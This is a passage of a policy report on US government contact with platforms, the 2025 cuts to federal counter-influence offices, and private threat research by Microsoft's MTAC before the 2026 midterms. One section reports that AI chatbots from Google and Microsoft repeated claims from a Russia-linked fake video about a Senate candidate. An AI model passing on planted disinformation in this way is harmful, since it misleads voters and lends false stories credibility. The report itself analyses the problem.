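The lawsuits that Warner blamed for disrupting this exchange presumably included the one that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued in 2022, arguing that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing lawful posts, especially about Covid-19 and the 2020 election.

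On July 4, 2023, a federal judge in Louisiana ordered many officials and agencies, including the FBI and CISA, to stop urging platforms to remove protected speech. The order specifically allowed warnings about foreign attempts to influence elections, but Meta reported that November that the government had paused information sharing on foreign election interference since July. Officials probably paused it because they did not want to test the limits of the exception in court.

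An appeals court narrowed the order, and the Supreme Court suspended it in October 2023 while it considered the case. On June 26, 2024, the justices ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury that the officials had caused and a court order could prevent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that platforms had their own reasons for moderating content and often used their own judgment. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that officials had coerced Facebook and that at least one plaintiff had standing.

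The Court therefore did not decide when a government request becomes unconstitutional pressure. Agencies could keep talking to companies but had no new legal test to follow. Knapp had described the FBI's sharing as current practice six weeks before the ruling, so the ruling did not restart it.

By then the Justice Department had its own procedure, adopted in February 2024, for giving social media companies information about foreign influence. Its inspector general found that it had no policy specific to such contact before that. Under the procedure, the FBI needs specific and credible facts that give it high confidence that a foreign actor is involved, and it must make clear that the company is free to do nothing.

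The lawsuit and the rules both concern what the government tells companies. Neither prevented Microsoft from giving MTAC's findings to the FBI. But Microsoft could be at a disadvantage when agencies tell it less, because a federal tip can show analysts where to look.

### The censorship objection

Critics of this contact argue that a company cannot treat an FBI message as ordinary advice, because the government can investigate and regulate the company, so even a polite tip may work as an instruction. Their best example is the Hunter Biden laptop story. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the House Judiciary Committee in an August 2024 letter that before the 2020 election the FBI had warned his company about a possible Russian disinformation operation involving the Biden family. By this account, a general warning was enough to make Facebook suspicious of the story, which it then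 demoted.

Defenders reply that sharing threat data is different from asking a company to remove speech. In their view, a phone number that links an account to a Russian operator is evidence of who runs the account, whatever it posts, while a company that takes down a post about vaccines on request is acting on an opinion. King had drawn the same distinction in May, when he urged the government to tell the public immediately if something came from a foreign source, whether or not it was true.

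The reply is convincing for the addresses and phone numbers that Knapp described. It is weaker for a warning like the one in 2020, which left Facebook to guess which stories were Russian. It also does not cover CISA's forwarding of state and local officials' reports of false election posts to platforms that year. Those posts could easily have come from Americans. CISA had stopped forwarding such reports by the 2022 midterms.

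Americans can also spread foreign fakes. Pro-Trump accounts with large followings boosted the claims about Walz, and one QAnon account's post had more than 4.3 million views before it was deleted, according to New Hampshire Public Radio. Proof that Russians made the video would not show that the account was Russian, so a platform that removed the post might be removing an American's speech.

MTAC's public reports are less of a problem, because Microsoft has no power over X or YouTube. The reports may still contribute to removals. Microsoft noted in September that some of Storm-1852's accounts had disappeared from social media after reports about the group. This would be government censorship only if officials were directing Microsoft's work or pressing the platforms to act on it. The published documents on the five cases contain no sign of either, but they reveal too little about private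 contact to rule either out.

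## Private threat intelligence after the federal cuts

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*, which adopted as government policy the view that federal contact with technology companies amounted to censorship. By the end of August, his administration had closed or reduced four federal efforts against foreign influence. Companies such as Microsoft could continue their own research, and the 2026 midterms were a test of how much of the lost federal work they could replace.

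### What changed in 2025

- February 5, the FBI. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force in the Justice Department's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), a memo to all staff. She also limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign interests to register. Prosecutors were to bring them only for conduct similar to "more traditional espionage". Civil enforcement continued.
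- February and March, CISA. The acting director, Bridget Bean, ordered a review of every post and programme that had touched election security since Trump's first term, CBS News reported. In a letter to Congress on March 4, CISA (2025) wrote that it had paused all election security activities during the review. It had also ended federal funding for the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), which gave election offices threat warnings and training. Those offices could still get the security assessments, exercises and help after an attack that CISA offers to other infrastructure.
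- April 16, the State Department. Marco Rubio, by then secretary of state, closed the office for countering foreign information manipulation. It was the remnant of the Global Engagement Center, which had more than 120 staff and a $61 million budget until Congress let its mandate expire in December 2024, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*.
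- August 20, ODNI. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Its core functions would move to ODNI's Mission Integration office and to the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, as set out in ODNI's *Fact Sheet*. Congress had barred the centre's formal closure until 2028. Emerson Brooking, a researcher at the Atlantic Council think tank, said Gabbard was ending it "in all but name", Newsday reported.

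### The administration's reasons and the critics' answer

ODNI based its free speech argument largely on the Hunter Biden laptop story, saying that in October 2020 the centre's predecessor had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to it. ODNI also accused "the previous administration" of using the centre and its predecessors to censor opponents. But Trump was president in October 2020, so the example is poor evidence of what the centre did under Biden.

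Critics pointed to the centre's work in 2024. According to Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, it had exposed foreign fakes, including a Russian video that appeared to show someone destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania, without recommending that any source be censored or telling people what to believe. That fairly describes the updates ODNI published that autumn, but it doesn't establish what officials told the platforms privately, in 2020 or later.

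Rubio said the State Department office had spent millions of dollars to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans", but gave no details. In a 2023 lawsuit, Texas and two conservative media companies had alleged that the Global Engagement Center funded technology that could make disfavoured news outlets unprofitable. The Justice Department settled the media companies' case in April 2026, so the court never ruled on whether the centre had broken the law. The department called the settlement the righting of a "historic wrong". Jeanne Shaheen, the top Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued that closing the successor office left the field to Russia and China.

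ODNI also argued that the Foreign Malign Influence Center was redundant because the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center already monitored foreign influence. Brooking disputed that the centre was redundant. ODNI expected to save at least $7 million a year on the centre, about 1% of the savings from Gabbard's whole reorganisation.

Later events give each side some support. Defense One's *ODNI assigns two to coordinate spy agencies on election security* (2026) reported that in May 2026 ODNI chose one official from each of those two bodies to coordinate the agencies' work on election threats, so there were still offices to take on the work. Before that, however, it had been unclear for months whether anyone was in charge of it. In July, Himes and Carson (2026), two House Democrats, raised concerns about reported cuts to career analysts at the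 National Intelligence Council, one of the two bodies that had supposedly taken over the work.

The administration also complained of politicisation. Bondi wrote that disbanding the task force would "end risks of further weaponization", and Senator Chuck Grassley called the unit "highly politicized", according to Newsday. Just Security replied that the Foreign Malign Influence Center had publicised Iran's efforts to undermine Trump as well as operations against his opponents. The government's statements on the hacking of Trump's campaign support this.

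### Federal help before the 2026 midterms

The cuts directly affected local election offices. CISA's agreement with the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs EI-ISAC, ended on September 30, 2025. CISA said it would support state and local governments itself, with access to grants, free scans for security weaknesses and regional advisers. EI-ISAC's sister centre, which serves state and local governments generally, started charging for membership on October 1, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center*.

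EI-ISAC also came to rely on paying members. Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Joseph Morelle, both Democrats, warned in a letter of September 2, 2026, that poorer election offices were missing out (Senator Padilla's office, 2026). They wrote that Congress had told CISA in April to continue the centre, but that CISA had given it none of the $39.6 million available. They also thought that CISA had only just begun to rehire staff and repair its relations with election officials, too late to finish before November.

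CISA had lost about a third of its workforce by August 10, when state voting officials joined its security call, according to Landers's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* (2026). Route Fifty's *Senator warns CISA election security pullback could leave midterms vulnerable* (2026) reports that the administration's 2027 budget proposal would end funding for the agency's election security programme. In autumn 2025, CISA officials said the agency was ready to help protect election infrastructure but did not answer questions about its plans for 2026, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

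Congress also had trouble getting information. Senators asked ODNI in September 2025 for a briefing on election threats, and in February 2026 Senator Padilla's office (2026) published a second letter complaining that ODNI had not replied. The Record's *US intelligence chief grilled on absence of election threats in security assessment* reported that in March, Gabbard had to defend an annual threat assessment that left out foreign threats to elections for the first time since 2017.

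By mid-October, state officials and companies were reporting less help from the federal government, according to *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Cooperation had weakened just as AI was making deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread. These accounts describe the state of cooperation but do not establish whether foreign operations had become more successful as a result.

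### The classified assessment

A week later, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, described a classified assessment that the agencies had just shared with Congress. They said Russia was trying to harm the Democratic Party and erode voters' confidence, Matishak (2026) reports in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*. China was running targeted influence efforts, and Iran and North Korea were also active. But Himes said there was no sign that any country had "either the capability or the intent to do interference", as opposed to influence.

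This account comes from two Democrats, whose party was Russia's reported target, and they were vague about how explicit Russia's actions had been. But they played down the more frightening threat, which makes it less likely that they were exaggerating. The findings also resemble what MTAC and ODNI said about Russia in 2024.

White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis responded that Trump had "done more than any other President to ensure we have free and fair elections", according to NPR's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim* (2026).

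Warner and Himes also reported better access under Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). That was a real change from February, when ODNI had not answered the senators' letter. But the improvement was for members of Congress, and states and companies had complained only a week earlier.

The midterms took place on November 3, 2026. Under the 45-day rule that applied in 2024, ODNI's assessment of foreign interference would be due by December 18.

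### MTAC since October 2024

MTAC published four election reports between April and October 2024, and in March 2026 its web page listed no later ones. The midterms were then eight months away, and MTAC may have published something afterwards, briefed officials privately or warned campaigns without announcing it. But it had published its outlook for the 2024 election a year before the vote, so its public output had changed. MTAC may have given the midterms lower priority than a presidential race.

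Microsoft as a whole was still reporting publicly on foreign governments. In July 2025, as Just Security noted, it exposed the use of malware by Russia's FSB security service against foreign embassies in Moscow. That was hacking, however, which is MSTIC's field.

Microsoft also covered influence operations in its annual Digital Defense Report. In the 2025 edition, it counted more than 200 instances in July 2025 of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, more than double the figure for July 2024 and more than ten times the figure for 2023. The count includes only what Microsoft identified, so some of the growth could come from analysts looking harder. It also does not measure how many people saw the fakes, which was the basis of Microsoft's relaxed judgement in 2024.

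### A fake that reached the chatbots

A case from the midterms suggests that view counts may be becoming a worse guide to a video's influence. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

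Jessica Brandt, who directed the Foreign Malign Influence Center during the 2024 election, argued in her article that a chatbot can give a false story more credibility than any social media post. A chatbot that draws on the kind of articles and posts Storm-1516 plants around its videos can also leave out the clumsy video that might have made a reader suspicious.

One case does not show how often this happens or whether it changed any votes. Chatbot answers, unlike X posts, have no public view count, so only the company that runs the chatbot can tell how many people received the false claim. This is awkward for Microsoft because MTAC's job is to expose Russian fakes, and a thorough report on this one would have to cover the company's own product. The day before the vote, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech companies brace for AI-driven election misinformation* that AI companies were already under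 pressure to protect the election because more Americans were turning to their tools for information.

### Other private reporting on the midterms

Microsoft was one of many private sources. Check Point, a security company, counted about 1,300 newly registered web addresses containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026, according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Criminals and foreign operators could use such addresses for fake sites, but county offices, campaigns and journalists register them too. The count is a reason to investigate further, though Check Point has a commercial interest in concern about these threats because it sells security products.

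Another firm warned in June that hackers were already preparing to disrupt the midterms. The firm did not address the Trump administration directly, although Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* (2026) pointed out that the administration was then trying to tighten the rules on mail-in voting.

In late October, researchers who track influence operations said Kremlin-backed groups were returning to tactics from earlier elections (Bond, 2026, *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*). This fits Warner and Himes's account of the classified assessment.

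Outside analysts rely heavily on such work. In *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (2026), Derek Tisler of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, used threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors to examine how foreign tactics were changing. The Brennan Center had also urged companies to report regularly on how foreign operations use their platforms and tools, with details of scale, and noted that OpenAI and Meta had published similar reports. Companies are free to stop publishing them. ODNI can also fall silent, as it did with the senators, but Congress can require the agency by law to report and can control its budget.

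### What companies cannot replace

Private researchers are good at finding out what happened on their own systems, as with the Iranian phishing email in 2024, and they can publish faster than ODNI, as with the Harris hit-and-run video. Companies with different products can also check one another's findings, since Google may see an operation in its email service and Meta may see the same operation in its account data.

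The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center's (MTAC) findings are much weaker on who gave the orders. A company cannot intercept a foreign official's messages or make a rival hand over account records. The US government supplied the evidence tying Ruza Flood to Russia's Presidential Administration, and prosecutors, not Microsoft, named the three Iranians accused of hacking Trump's campaign. Without that kind of help from the government, MTAC can still recognise a familiar group, but it has to infer more about who is directing it.

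The government also has fewer ways to act on findings about influence operations. The FBI can still investigate a crime if Microsoft catches Iranian hackers in a campaign's email. But the task force that specialised in covert propaganda networks no longer exists, and Bondi's memo rules out many of the criminal charges that might have followed when MTAC exposed one. Microsoft can still publish its findings, and the platforms can decide whether to act on them.

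Warner and Himes expected Trump to reject a defeat in the midterms, possibly by claiming foreign interference. They asked Clayton and CIA Director John Ratcliffe to be available on election day, so that Himes could at least say on television that no briefing had supported such a claim. Even if MTAC reported that it had seen no interference, it could not say what the intelligence agencies had seen.

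But researchers whom the president cannot fire are useful when the government itself makes a doubtful claim about foreign meddling. In July 2026, for example, Trump gave a televised address warning that election systems were vulnerable to foreign attack and alleging that China had tried to influence the 2020 election. He gave no evidence of disrupted elections or miscounted ballots, and the Chinese actions he cited involved the legal acquisition of voter rolls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*. Microsoft is only partly independent of the federal government, which is also a customer.

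### The 2023 email breach

Lawmakers also have reason to question Microsoft. In May and June 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. The State Department discovered the intrusion and alerted Microsoft. In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

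The board's criticism of Microsoft's public statements is more relevant to MTAC. In September 2023 the company published a post with its theory of how the hackers had obtained the key. It later found that it had no evidence for part of that theory, but did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. MTAC's readers also depend on Microsoft to correct its mistakes, and they are less likely to spot one because they cannot see the technical evidence.

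None of this makes MTAC's attributions wrong. Smith told the House Homeland Security Committee in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report. The board had been able to question the company at length, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. The early cuts therefore weakened outside scrutiny of Microsoft just as the country was relying more on private research.

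### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, such as malicious code or addresses, with the government or one another. The law lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that November and then extended it to September 30, 2026, five weeks before the midterms.

Even when in force, the law suits MSTIC's work better than MTAC's. It clearly covers information like the address behind a phishing email, but it probably does not cover a judgement that Russians hired an actor to lie about a candidate, unless hacking was also involved.
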